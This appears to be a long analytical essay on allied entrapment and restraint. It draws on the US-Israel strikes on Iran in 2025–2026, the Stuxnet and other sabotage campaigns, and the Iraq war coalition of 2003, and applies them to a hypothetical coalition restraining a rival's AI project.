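Israel had stronger reasons to attack in 2025 than in 2012. Trump had left the nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran had since expanded its uranium enrichment. Israel had weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon and, in October 2024, badly damaged Iran's air defences, which Iran was likely to rebuild. Trump opened talks with Iran in April 2025, and Netanyahu feared an agreement that would let Iran continue some enrichment.

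Trump at first restrained Netanyahu. The *New York Times* reported in April that Trump had declined to help with an attack that Israel wanted to carry out in May. In late May he said he had told Netanyahu an attack would be inappropriate while a deal was close. On 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile bases, commanders and scientists. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called it a unilateral action and said the United States was not involved, though American forces soon helped to shoot down the missiles Iran fired back. It is still unclear how firmly Trump had objected in private, but he praised the attack within hours.

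Israel could damage the enrichment plant at Natanz but still could not destroy the one at Fordow, so it asked the United States to do it. On 22 June American bombers dropped fourteen of the largest bunker-busting bombs on the two plants, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site. Iran gave notice and then launched a limited attack on an American base in Qatar. Trump announced a ceasefire. When Israeli aircraft took off to punish an alleged violation, he publicly ordered Israel to bring its pilots home, and most turned back.

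Each government got much of what it wanted. Israel got the help that Obama had refused to promise, and the United States fought for a day and then stopped the war. Iran's weak response also gave Trump the impression that another war would be quick.

### The joint attack of February 2026

Netanyahu made a fairly modest request when he visited Trump in Florida in December 2025. According to Mazzetti and colleagues, he asked Trump to approve Israeli strikes on Iran's missile sites in the coming months. He feared that Iran would build missiles faster than anyone could build interceptors to stop them, and would use the missiles to shield a revived nuclear programme.

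In mid-January 2026 Trump threatened to strike Iran for killing protesters. This time Netanyahu asked him to wait, because Israel needed more interceptors and air defences before it could withstand Iranian retaliation. Trump agreed, and the United States was not ready for a long war either. It had no aircraft carriers in the region, and air defences were weak at bases that housed about 40,000 troops.

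On 11 February Netanyahu presented a larger plan at the White House. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns*, a *New York Times* article republished by The Irish Times in 2026, describes the meeting based on interviews with unnamed officials. Netanyahu argued that a joint attack could destroy Iran's missile programme in weeks, leave Iran too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, and help its people overthrow the government. Trump replied, "Sounds good to me."

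American analysts studied the plan overnight and thought the two countries could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's military, but that the uprising and the new secular government were unrealistic. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, called the scenarios for regime change "farcical". General Dan Caine, the top military officer, said the Israelis habitually oversold their plans because they knew they needed American help. Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem", and remained interested in the parts his analysts considered feasible.

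Meanwhile, Trump's envoys were negotiating with Iran. They offered it free nuclear fuel if it gave up enrichment, but Iran refused. The envoys thought a deal was possible but would take months. The talks also gave the United States time to finish its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. Then the CIA learned that Khamenei and other leaders would be in the same compound on the morning of Saturday 28 February, and told Israel. Netanyahu urged quick action, and on Friday afternoon Trump gave the order to attack.

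Washington had restrained Israel in 2012 partly by sharing intelligence. In 2026 shared intelligence helped to set the date of the war.

### Who pulled whom?

After both attacks, critics said that Israel had entrapped the United States. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025) reports that the scholars Jonathan Kirshner and Daryl Press thought Israel had dragged the United States into the June 2025 war. Jan (2026), in *A Blank Check for Israel and the War with Iran*, argues the same about the 2026 attack.

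#### Israel pulled the United States in

Jan relies mainly on Rubio, who told reporters that the administration knew Israel was going to act and that this would "precipitate an attack against American forces". He had told congressional leaders much the same four days before the war, and concluded that the United States might as well attack too. Trump gave Tucker Carlson, a commentator who opposed the war, the impression that he had no choice but to join an attack that Israel would launch. Jan argues that decades of nearly unconditional support had let Israel set the agenda. She does not claim that Israel tricked anyone, and she argues that a president could have refused, as George H. W. Bush did when he withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees in 1991.

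Rubio's statement is important evidence, but he had a motive for making it, because a government accused of starting an unnecessary war gains from saying that the war was coming anyway. Some Democrats also found the reasoning circular, since Trump had made American forces more exposed to retaliation by sending so many of them to the region. And Netanyahu had asked for approval in December and for a delay in January, which suggests that he didn't feel free to start a war whenever he liked and count on Trump to join it. None of the accounts shows Trump telling him in February that Israel would be on its own if it attacked, so we don't know whether Israel would have gone ahead after such a warning.

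The charge of entrapment is stronger for June 2025. Israel attacked while Washington was negotiating with Iran, and without that attack the United States would probably not have bombed Fordow that month. This is good evidence of entanglement but weaker evidence of entrapment, because Trump waited nine days, chose targets he had his own reasons to destroy, and then forced a halt.

#### The United States used Israel

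American diplomats had used the threat of an Israeli attack as a bargaining tool in 2012, and Trump may have hoped to do something similar in 2025. Once Israel had attacked and gained control of Iran's skies, American bombers could complete the attack at less risk. The Reagan Foundation's *Burden Sharing, Hard Power, and the US-Israel Alliance* praises Israel as a model ally that shared intelligence and did much of the fighting in both wars. Hvylya's *Netanyahu privately told Trump to finish the Iran war and Trump listened* quotes Trump as telling *TIME* that the Israelis would "do what I tell them".

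Buğra Sari also puts most of the responsibility on Washington. According to the Middle East Policy Council's summary, *Can Washington Change the Incentives for War?*, he argues that the decisive cause of the 2026 war was an American strategy of enabling Israel while making extreme demands of Iran. This seems right about who could have prevented the war, but it doesn't show that Washington was directing Israel. Netanyahu brought the plan for regime change to Trump, whose analysts rejected half of it. If the United States was using Israel, it also took on a large share of the fighting and the retaliation.

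#### Their aims had converged

The Irish Times account best supports this reading. Trump considered Iran uniquely dangerous and had wanted its government gone for years. Iran had plotted to kill him, and he had grown more confident because American forces had captured Venezuela's president in January without losing a soldier. Several advisers said he had made up his mind weeks before the attack. He was also ready to strike in January, when Netanyahu wanted to wait.

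But the agreement was mainly between Trump and Netanyahu. Vice President JD Vance told Trump the war was a bad idea, Rubio preferred to keep up economic pressure, and Caine warned about dwindling weapons stocks. These accounts call for some caution, because officials in an unpopular war have reason to emphasize their doubts. Still, Trump's advisers had objected to parts of the Israeli plan, and he did not adopt all of it. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu’s* reports that, after leaks, lobbying by allies and hesitation among the Kurds, the White House also dropped a proposal for Kurdish fighters to invade Iran from Iraq.

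American and Israeli aims diverged again once the war began. Some American officials hoped that a pragmatic group of Iranian officers would take over and make a deal. Jan notes that the first strikes killed several of the likely successors, though it is unclear whether the weapons were American or Israeli.

Converging American and Israeli interests explain most of the US decision to attack Iran in February 2026. Israel influenced the timing and probably the scale, since Trump had been leaning toward a small strike before mid-February. Vance also influenced the scale by arguing that if the United States attacked at all, it should "go big and go fast". Glenn Snyder's definition of entrapment includes wars over partly shared interests, so a critic could still apply the term here. But it fits the United States poorly, because the United States had threatened to attack first.

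A better example comes from June 2026. The United States had agreed a ceasefire with Iran in April and wanted a settlement. After Israel bombed Beirut, Iran fired about ten missiles at Israel, and Trump told Netanyahu to stand down, according to the Washington Examiner's *America’s restraint is Iran’s best ally* (2026), an opinion piece. Netanyahu struck Iran anyway. In Axios' *Behind the scenes* (2026), Trump complained of "very late notice", with the aircraft already on their way, but said he had the attack limited. In the same article, an Israeli official confirmed that Netanyahu had discussed targets with Rubio. American forces then helped to intercept the missiles that Iran fired in return. Israel had drawn them into fighting that Trump had tried to prevent, though only to defend Israel.

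### An ally that can do the job alone

Panetta once told Barak that Israel could give Iran "a black eye" but only the United States could deliver the knockout punch. That gap helped Washington in 2012. A simple comparison shows why. Let a be the ally's chance of success if it attacks now, b its stronger partner's chance if the partner attacks later, and q the chance that the partner really will. If the ally's own opportunity is about to disappear and the costs are similar either way, it should wait when

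q × b > a.

If, for example, Israel had a 40 per cent chance of stopping Iran's programme and the United States had a 90 per cent chance, Israel should have waited if it thought the United States was at least 45 per cent likely to act. Obama's speeches and Panetta's new bomb might have persuaded Israel that the United States was that likely to act.

The comparison changes if an Israeli attack could draw in the United States. Suppose the United States was 50 per cent likely to step in after an Israeli attack failed. Israel's chance of success would rise from 40 to 67 per cent, and it should wait only if it thought the United States was at least 75 per cent likely to act on its own. A weak ally with a sympathetic partner may therefore be hard to restrain. In June 2025 Israel attacked although it could not destroy Fordow alone, and American bombers struck nine days later.

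A coalition member that could wreck a data centre by itself would be even harder to restrain. If such a member had an 80 per cent chance of success alone, it should wait only if it thought its partner was at least 89 per cent likely to act, and few governments can make a promise that credible. Waiting would also be riskier than it was with Iran, where American bombs could still reach Fordow years later. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right that an AI project could gain a decisive lead within months, a partner that promised to act later might miss its own chance.

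A coalition would still have some leverage over a hawkish member that can attack alone, because that member may need help to survive the retaliation. In January 2026 Netanyahu asked Trump to put off an American strike because Israel did not yet have enough interceptors for Iran's response. A coalition could threaten to withhold this kind of protection from a member that strikes without approval. To carry out that threat in June 2026, the United States would have had to let Iranian missiles through to Tel Aviv.

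## Sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as an alternative to war

American bombers first hit Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, but the United States and Israel had been secretly damaging the programme since at least 2008. Washington hoped that sabotage would slow the programme and give Israel a reason not to bomb Iran. Secret attacks also seem to suit allies who fear entrapment, because those allies don't have to lend airfields or publicly promise support.

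### Stuxnet

Iran resumed enriching uranium at Natanz, its main enrichment site, in 2006. According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), George W. Bush saw two poor choices: supporting an Israeli air strike or continuing with diplomacy that might not satisfy Israel. He told his staff he needed a third option, and they proposed a cyberattack. American and Israeli specialists built the malware together, and it became known as Stuxnet after it spread beyond Natanz in 2010.

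Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin very fast. Stuxnet changed their speed so that some broke, while the control room saw normal readings. Drawing on interviews with unnamed officials, the journalist David Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that the staff blamed bad parts or incompetence, and that some of them lost their jobs. When a few centrifuges failed, he wrote, the staff shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage.

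The main estimates agree that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, but they disagree about when. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used international inspectors' reports to date the loss to late 2009 or early 2010. The loss was more than a tenth of the 8,692 centrifuges Iran had installed. The officials Sanger cites counted nearly 1,000 lost out of 5,000 working machines, and dated this to the summer of 2010. Albright and colleagues, of the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out poor manufacturing. Up to 10 per cent of Iran's centrifuges broke in an ordinary year.

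Estimates of the delay vary more. The Obama administration privately put it at 18 months to two years, but some experts inside and outside the government doubted this because Iran's enrichment had steadily recovered. In early 2011 the Institute concluded that Stuxnet had helped to slow the plant's expansion but had not delayed growth in Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, according to Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011). These judgements are partly about different things, so the operation could count as a success for a government worried about how many centrifuges Iran would have in two years but not for one worried about the uranium Iran already had.

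The political scientist Jon Lindsay argued in his 2013 study, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, that Stuxnet's complexity showed that cyber weapons favour strong states over weak ones, contrary to what many people had expected. He added in *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange with Lucas Kello, that the attackers made enrichment less efficient but avoided causing a catastrophic breakdown, apparently because they were worried about getting caught. An ally that wanted proof of results would have found such damage less convincing than a bombed building.

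### Sabotage as a way to reassure Israel

According to Sanger, the United States brought Israel into the operation partly for its technical skill and its knowledge of Natanz. American officials also wanted to dissuade Israel from an air strike, and thought the Israelis would believe in the sabotage only if they were involved in every aspect. Obama told aides that if it failed, Israel might attack before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work.

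The Diplomat's *The Trick to Sabotaging Iran* (2011) also suggested that Washington might be pursuing covert action because it saw no other way to keep Israel from rushing into something worse. Scott Shane of the *New York Times*, in an article that the Carnegie Endowment circulated in January 2012, wrote that the campaign seemed intended to make the debate over a military strike irrelevant. Most of this evidence comes from unnamed American officials, who had an interest in presenting sabotage as a way to prevent a war. But the decision to share such a secret weapon with Israel makes more sense if it was partly meant to reassure the Israelis.

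It is harder to show that the reassurance worked, because Washington was also restraining Israel by other means. At best, sabotage bought time for those other measures, since Israel was still preparing a strike in 2011, after Stuxnet had done most of its damage. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, recalled that conflict was looming during Obama's first term, according to the Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes. Left Unspoken on Iran?*.

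### Killings and explosions

The campaign also included attacks on people and buildings. Analysts attribute most of these attacks to Israel alone. The *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, later reported what Israel had told Washington about the two most serious attacks.

| Attack | What Washington knew | What Iran did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–12: attackers killed four scientists | American officials denied any part in the killings | Israel blamed Iran for bombs aimed at Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia |
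| July 2020: an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges | Unclear | Iran announced a new hall inside a mountain |
| November 2020: attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel considered the head of Iran's weapons work | Israel had briefed senior Trump officials, who supported the plan | Iran's parliament rushed through a law that required 20 per cent enrichment and reduced inspections |
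| April 2021: an explosion cut the power to the underground plant at Natanz | Israel gave less than two hours' notice | Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent |

Israel rarely admits such operations, though Yossi Cohen, a former head of the Mossad, came close to claiming several in a television interview in June 2021.

The April 2021 explosion came five days after Iran and the other parties to the 2015 nuclear agreement opened talks in Vienna on restoring it. The White House said the United States was not involved. Intelligence officials estimated that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production in the damaged plant, but within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent in another building at the same site, having never before exceeded 20 per cent.

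Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, presented the move as an answer to the sabotage. Iran also wanted bargaining power in Vienna and was already expanding its programme, so it might have eventually taken this step anyway, but the attack gave it an occasion. Netanyahu cited the resulting stock of uranium when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Sabotage may therefore have postponed an Israeli attack in 2010 and contributed to the one in 2025.

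### How secrecy can keep allies out of a war

Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) gives the best explanation of why secret attacks might be less likely to escalate. He argued that the powerful states he studied hid their part in foreign wars to keep those wars limited. As War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?* explains, the governments involved usually know who is doing what, and the secrecy mostly keeps the public from finding out. Leaders then face less pressure from hawks at home.

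A target that discovers a secret operation can help to hide it. The Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars* argues that by staying silent, the target avoids having to respond and signals that it does not want to escalate. A Lawfare review of Carson's book mentions the case of Soviet pilots who secretly fought American pilots during the Korean War. Both governments knew but did not tell their publics.

Iran's behaviour offers some support for the idea that a state is less likely to retaliate openly for an attack nobody claims. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and said so. Five days later Iran openly fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq. When attackers killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that November and nobody claimed responsibility, Iran blamed Israel but fired no missiles. The comparison is imperfect, because Soleimani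 was far more prominent and Iran was waiting for Joe Biden, who had promised to return to diplomacy, to take office. Iran also played down the Stuxnet cyberattack. Its president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted only that software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

Restraint can have other causes. In 2011 RealClearWorld's *The Risks of Covert Warfare Between Israel & Iran* suggested that Iran was holding back because it suspected that the attacks were meant to provoke it and provide a pretext for a larger war. Iran's silence during the first Stuxnet attacks is not evidence of restraint, because it did not yet know it was under attack. Most of Carson's cases also involve outside powers fighting in someone else's war. Sabotage on a state's own territory, against a programme its leaders have praised for years, may be harder to ignore.

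Secrecy also helps an enforcement coalition because host states do not have to lend runways and prime ministers do not have to win parliamentary votes. Partners can deny involvement, often truthfully. The hawkish member can also act without asking them for public promises of support, which are often how entrapment begins. Some scholars whom Aanonsen discusses think cyberattacks can reduce pressure in a crisis by giving a leader who has to act an alternative to military force.

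### What partners lose when nobody tells them

A partner can honestly deny an operation only if it had no part in it, but a partner that knows nothing about the operation cannot object to it. In April 2021, Israel gave Washington less than two hours' notice of an attack on Iran's nuclear programme, too little time to realistically assess the attack or ask Israel to call it off. Israeli officials said they had given so little warning because Americans had leaked earlier operations, which American officials denied. The United States was then trying to negotiate with Iran over the same programme that its closest partner in the region had attacked.

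Even partners who run an operation together may not know everything about it. When Stuxnet escaped from Natanz in 2010, an official briefing Obama suspected Israel had modified the code, and added, "we don't know if we were part of that activity". Biden, then vice president, blamed the Israelis, though Sanger reports that it is unclear who made the error that let it escape. Smaller partners may know even less. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an agent who helped with the operation at Natanz, and that Dutch ministers had known nothing about it.

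Discovery can then expose every state that took part. Gulf News' *Ten consequences of US covert war against Iran* contrasts reports that the Mossad had arranged the killings of scientists with Iran's claim that the United States, Britain and Israel were all behind them. Retaliation may also reach states that took no part. In August 2012 malware erased data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. Saudi Arabia had no known role in Stuxnet. Iran may instead have been responding to a similar attack on its own oil industry that April, but targeting Saudi Arabia would have been no fairer in that case.

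Repeated sabotage can also make the target harder to stop. Maher (2012), in *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program*, argued that covert action had become counterproductive because it deepened the hostility between Washington and Tehran and made compromise harder. The two countries still reached a nuclear agreement three years later, so the sabotage of those years did not make one impossible. The later attacks fit his warning better. Iran moved some work into a mountain, and after an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021 damaged inspectors' cameras, it kept them from installing new ones for about six months. The coalition's other members may depend on such inspections to judge whether a strike is necessary.

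Sabotage has preceded an open attack before. In April 1979 Israeli agents blew up parts for an Iraqi reactor at a French port, without France's consent. This delayed the reactor by about six months, and in 1981 Israel bombed it. In Iran, cyber operations reportedly accompanied the open American and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026, according to CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*.

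### Sabotaging an AI project

Covert sabotage is one of the milder steps in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but corrupting a training run may cause less delay than breaking Iran's centrifuges did. Iran had to build replacements under sanctions, whereas an AI developer regularly saves copies of a system during training and can restart from one made before the corruption. A developer that notices the corruption after a month loses about a month of work, plus the time it needs to find the cause, so a long delay usually requires the attackers to stay hidden for a long time. Damage to chips or power equipment would be closer to the Iranian case, because replacements take time to obtain.

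Fear of sabotage might set the target back more than the sabotage itself. Iran's engineers shut down 164 centrifuges when only a few had failed, and an AI developer that no longer trusted its results might repeat months of tests.

A coalition would find it hard to measure how much sabotage had delayed an AI programme. Suppose the target expects to finish a new system in June, and sabotage delays it by three months. Meanwhile, its researchers discover a method that saves three months, so the system still appears in June. The partners who favoured sabotage could say it prevented a March release, while the hawkish member could say it achieved nothing and only missiles would work. At Natanz, inspectors reported on the centrifuges every quarter, and analysts still disagreed about the delay. Reassuring a frightened ally was one of the main reasons for using sabotage against Iran, but it would do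 little to reassure one about AI without comparable inspections of data centres.

The target could also blame sabotage for an ordinary malfunction. Suppose that ordinary causes produce 20 serious training failures for every one caused by a saboteur. With no other evidence, the chance that a particular failure was sabotage is 1 in 21. But a government that has already found one real attack will suspect many more. In the summer of 2020, a series of fires and explosions across Iran led to speculation about Israeli sabotage, although some were probably accidents.

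Even if the target correctly concluded that it had been sabotaged, it might blame the wrong state. Coalition members that had falsely denied earlier operations would have trouble convincing it that they were innocent this time.

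## The Iraq war coalition: disputed intelligence and national vetoes, 2002–2003

In March 2003 American, British and other troops invaded Iraq, mainly on the grounds that it had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles years earlier. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after he lost the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council ordered him to disarm. UN inspectors dismantled his nuclear programme before they left in 1998. They returned in November 2002 under Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to comply. Over the next four months, allied governments read the same inspection reports and reached opposite conclusions about whether to fight.

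### What each government knew

The fullest record comes from the Iraq Inquiry (2016), a British investigation led by John Chilcot.

| Who | Main evidence | View of Iraq's weapons | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own intelligence, defectors' stories and allies' reports | Iraq was making chemical and biological weapons again | Remove Saddam, a goal President George W. Bush had adopted by the end of 2001 |
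| Britain | Its own and allied intelligence, and the records of the earlier inspections | Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but could not build a nuclear one while sanctions worked | Disarm Iraq, preferably with UN approval, and stay close to Washington |
| France and Germany | Their own intelligence and the new inspections | Iraq might well have banned weapons | Let the inspections continue |
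| UN inspectors | Site visits, documents and interviews in Iraq | They had found no such weapons, but Iraq had left many questions unanswered | Several more months of work |

Much of the American case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested on one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. German intelligence officers had questioned him and passed on reports, but did not let the CIA interview him before the war. Governments that repeated his claims seemed to confirm each other independently, but they were relying on the same man.

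On 14 February 2003 Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, told the Security Council that his team had found no weapons of mass destruction and that the items Iraq could not account for might not exist. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no evidence of banned nuclear work. On 7 March Blix said that Iraq had become more cooperative since late January, but that he would still need months to finish the inspections.

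Between those reports, Blix suggested to the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that there might not be much to find. Blair replied that "even German and French intelligence were sure" that Iraq had the weapons. Blix thought they seemed unsure about the mobile laboratories, and added that it would be absurd if 250,000 men invaded Iraq and found very little. If Blair was right about French and German intelligence, the allies disagreed less about whether Iraq had weapons than about how dangerous they were and whether inspectors could deal with them.

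The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found no credible sign that Iraq had made more. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's adviser to the group, testified in October 2004 that Iraq had also eliminated its biological stockpiles and nuclear programme after the 1991 war, according to Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*. Saddam still hoped to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended. Some of the suspicion was his own doing, because he had wanted other countries to think he was better armed than he was, as PBS (2004) reported.

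### Honest and convenient disagreement

Two governments can sincerely draw opposite conclusions from inspections that find nothing. Suppose both begin 90 per cent sure that a country has hidden weapons. One thinks a round of inspection would miss existing weapons 30 per cent of the time, and the other thinks 90 per cent. If five independent rounds find nothing, the first government should be about 2 per cent sure the weapons exist, while the second should still be 84 per cent sure.

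Britain reasoned much like the second government. Its Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, attributed the inspectors' lack of finds to Iraq's skill at concealment and treated Iraq's denials as further deceit. It had some reason to, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But the Iraq Inquiry found that the committee and the policy officials never examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons. The Inquiry thought Blix's report of 7 March should certainly have prompted a review.

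Other evidence suggests that policy affected how carefully governments examined the intelligence. In March 2002 Britain's foreign secretary, Jack Straw, read a draft paper about four countries with dangerous weapons programmes. He wrote that it had to show "why there is an exceptional threat from Iraq" but did not quite do so yet. British intelligence considered Iraq a less serious proliferation threat than Iran, Libya or North Korea. That September Blair wrote in the foreword to a public dossier that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, though the Inquiry did not question that Blair believed it. But by early January 2003 he had concluded that war was likely and that Britain should fully support the United States if it came, so he had little to gain from reopening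 the question.

Governments that wanted to stay out had also chosen their policies early. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, ruled out taking part while campaigning for re-election in 2002, before the inspectors returned. His doubts about the case for war proved right, but he could not have based his decision on the inspectors' findings.

France's position is harder to judge. On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote against a resolution authorising war "regardless of the circumstances", and British ministers blamed him for the diplomatic failure. But in the same interview he said that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not do their job. Four days later he offered to discuss shortening the 120 days France had envisaged for inspections. Britain's ambassador in Paris had warned London not to take French statements at face value.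 Washington was unwilling to delay the invasion, so nobody found out whether France would have supported a war if inspections had failed.

The British cabinet minister Robin Cook resigned on 17 March 2003. He thought that Iraq probably had biological toxins and battlefield chemical weapons, but nothing that could strike a city, and he saw no reason to attack while inspectors were blocking its weapons programme. Cook was wrong about what Iraq had, but he judged its threat to Britain much better than Blair did. Members of a coalition might likewise agree that a rival had a dangerous AI system but disagree about whether they had to act immediately.

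### NATO and the defence of Turkey

Turkey borders Iraq and expected to be a target if war began. In January 2003 the United States asked NATO to plan for Turkey's defence. France, Germany and Belgium had each promised to protect Turkey if it were threatened, but they objected to the request because they thought planning for an Iraqi attack would imply that war was coming while inspectors were still trying to prevent one. Belgium wanted to avoid taking "the first step in the build-up to war", according to Deutsche Welle's *Belgium Proposes Compromise in NATO Dispute* (2003).

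NATO makes decisions by consensus. Its secretary-general, George Robertson, tried a "silence procedure", under which planning for Turkey's defence would start automatically unless a member objected by 10 February. France, Germany and Belgium all objected, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2003) reported that day. According to the Los Angeles Times' *3 in NATO Block Defense Aid to Turkey*, Turkey then became the first member in NATO's 54-year history to invoke Article 4 of its treaty, which requires consultation when a member feels threatened.

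Robertson moved the matter to the Defence Planning Committee, where France had no seat because it had left NATO's military structures in 1966. On 16 February, after 13 hours of talks, Germany and Belgium gave way. NATO's *Decision Sheet of the Defence Planning Committee* (2003) authorised planning for surveillance aircraft, missile defences, and protection against chemical and biological weapons. It stated that the decision "relates only to the defence of Turkey" and did not commit NATO to any other operation.

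Changing committees removed only the French veto. Germany and Belgium, the other two objectors, still had to agree, and the promise that NATO was not joining an invasion probably made that easier. Both remained wary of entrapment. In March, when Turkey seemed ready to send more troops into northern Iraq, Germany threatened to withdraw its crews from the surveillance aircraft, and Belgium took the same position.

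The delay did little military harm, because the war had not started and the Netherlands sent missile defences without waiting for NATO. It did more harm to trust, and Turkey's prime minister, Abdullah Gul, said it had hurt the alliance's credibility. A coalition planning to sabotage an AI project could avoid a similar quarrel by agreeing on each member's air and cyber defence well before anyone proposes an attack. If it waited for a crisis, members that opposed the attack might block the defences too.

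### Turkey closes the northern route

The United States also wanted to station 62,000 troops in Turkey and invade Iraq from the north as well as the south. In return it offered $6 billion in aid, part of which Turkey could have used to support up to $24 billion in loan guarantees. The governing party held 363 of the 550 seats in parliament, and both governments expected the plan to pass.

On 1 March, 264 members voted in favour, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. Some deputies left the closed session and told reporters that the motion had passed. About 40 minutes later the speaker announced that it had failed, as RFE/RL reported, because Turkey's constitution required a majority of the 533 members present, which was 267 votes, three more than the government had.

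The main explanations come from *Iraq*, a Congressional Research Service report written two months later. Most Turks strongly opposed the war, and many politicians feared it would create an independent Kurdish state in Iraq, encourage Kurdish separatists in Turkey, and damage the economy. The president suggested that the deployment would be unconstitutional without clearer UN approval. The party's leaders let their members vote freely and did little to persuade them, and 99 voted against. Three ministers also opposed the motion, although the cabinet had sent it to parliament unanimously.

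Better intelligence about Iraq's weapons would probably not have changed many of these votes. Turkey's generals had never considered Saddam a threat, and most of the objections concerned what would happen to Turkey after he fell. Similarly, a coalition might fail to win over a reluctant host state by showing it more evidence about the target's AI if the host's real concern was trade, refugees or retaliation.

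Three days after the vote, the head of the armed forces, General Hilmi Ozkok, made the best case for joining. He said Turkey could not prevent the war and would suffer the same damage whether or not it took part, but that helping would bring compensation and shorten the war. He was counting only the extra harm from joining, not the harm Turkey would suffer anyway. Several members of parliament said they would now change their votes. The armed forces had declined to support the motion publicly before it failed.

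The refusal closed the northern route but did not stop the invasion. American ships carrying an infantry division's equipment left the Turkish coast for Kuwait, and Iraq could move troops from the north to defend Baghdad. Paratroopers later opened a smaller front in the north. Turkey had kept out a foreign army without breaking with Washington. After the invasion began, it let American aircraft and missiles cross its airspace, but did not let aircraft use its air bases for attacks or refuelling. Turkey lost the large aid package, though Congress later approved $1 billion in aid.

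### The British votes of 2003 and 2013

Blair could legally have sent British troops to war without asking parliament, but he had promised a vote. On 26 February, 199 members of the House of Commons supported an amendment calling the case for war "as yet unproven". Straw privately advised Blair to prepare to keep Britain out of the war if most Labour MPs refused to support military action.

The prospect of losing Britain gave Blair some influence. The British embassy in Washington reported that fighting without Britain had been compared to playing football without the quarterback. Bush agreed to seek another UN resolution, largely to help Blair win the vote in Parliament, and to hold off the attack until MPs had voted. But he refused to give the inspectors more time. When Blair asked on 9 March for a short delay, Bush reportedly replied that if the resolution failed he would find another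 way to involve Britain.

On 18 March the Commons approved the war by 412 votes to 149. By the time of the vote, Britain had deployed a large force to the region, the UN talks had ended, and Bush had given Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. The invasion began two days later. A vote held this late gives a legislature little chance to change the coalition's plan. It can still refuse to take part, but only by abandoning an ally just before the fighting starts.

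Fear of losing American support mattered as much to Britain as Iraq's weapons. Ministers worried that standing aside would damage cooperation with the United States, and Blair thought full support was the best way to influence Bush. The Iraq Inquiry doubted both judgements. It noted that the alliance had survived disagreements over Suez and Vietnam, and that French and German opposition in 2003 seemed to have done no lasting harm. Blair did help persuade Bush to go to the UN in 2002, but he never made British support conditional, and Washington overruled him on the timing. The Inquiry had 13 years of hindsight that Blair lacked, but Britain still seems to have sacrificed a great deal to guard against a danger that was smaller than it looked.

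Ten years after the invasion of Iraq, Britain's parliament refused to back military action against Syria. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Britain, France and the United States blamed Syria's government and prepared to bomb it. David Cameron, then prime minister, acknowledged that the Iraq war had damaged public trust in such claims. On 29 August the Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes to 272, even though he had promised another vote before British forces took part in any strike.

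Two days later, President Barack Obama announced that he would ask Congress for permission to attack. He later named Cameron's defeat as one of his reasons for hesitating. Congress had still not held a decisive vote when Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and the strike did not take place. Many Americans also opposed an attack and Obama had doubts of his own, but the British vote helped to stop an attack by an ally that did not need British forces. The Turkish parliament had only made an invasion harder, because Bush was determined to fight in 2003, whereas Obama was looking for political support.

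### Do parliaments keep states out of allied wars?

Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall compared European states' involvement in the Iraq war and found that governments tended to contribute less where parliaments had more power over military deployments. This suggests that a veto can protect a state from entrapment, but states that are already wary of war may be the ones that give their parliaments such powers. The war was also very unpopular in most of Europe, and a parliament might do little to restrain a government whose voters wanted to fight.

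Recorded votes also don't capture much of a veto's effect. A prime minister who expects to lose may never ask for a vote, or may offer allies only transport and medical teams. Others may use parliament as an excuse to refuse something they did not want to do. The Turkish case is useful because the leaders put the request to a vote and were surprised by the result, so parliament clearly changed what Turkey did.

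Secret sabotage would avoid most of these checks, so an enforcement coalition could give a small committee in each member's parliament access to the intelligence and the power to refuse. This would slow an attack and risk leaks. But if a legislature learned about the coalition only when the target retaliated, it might refuse to pay for its partners' defence.

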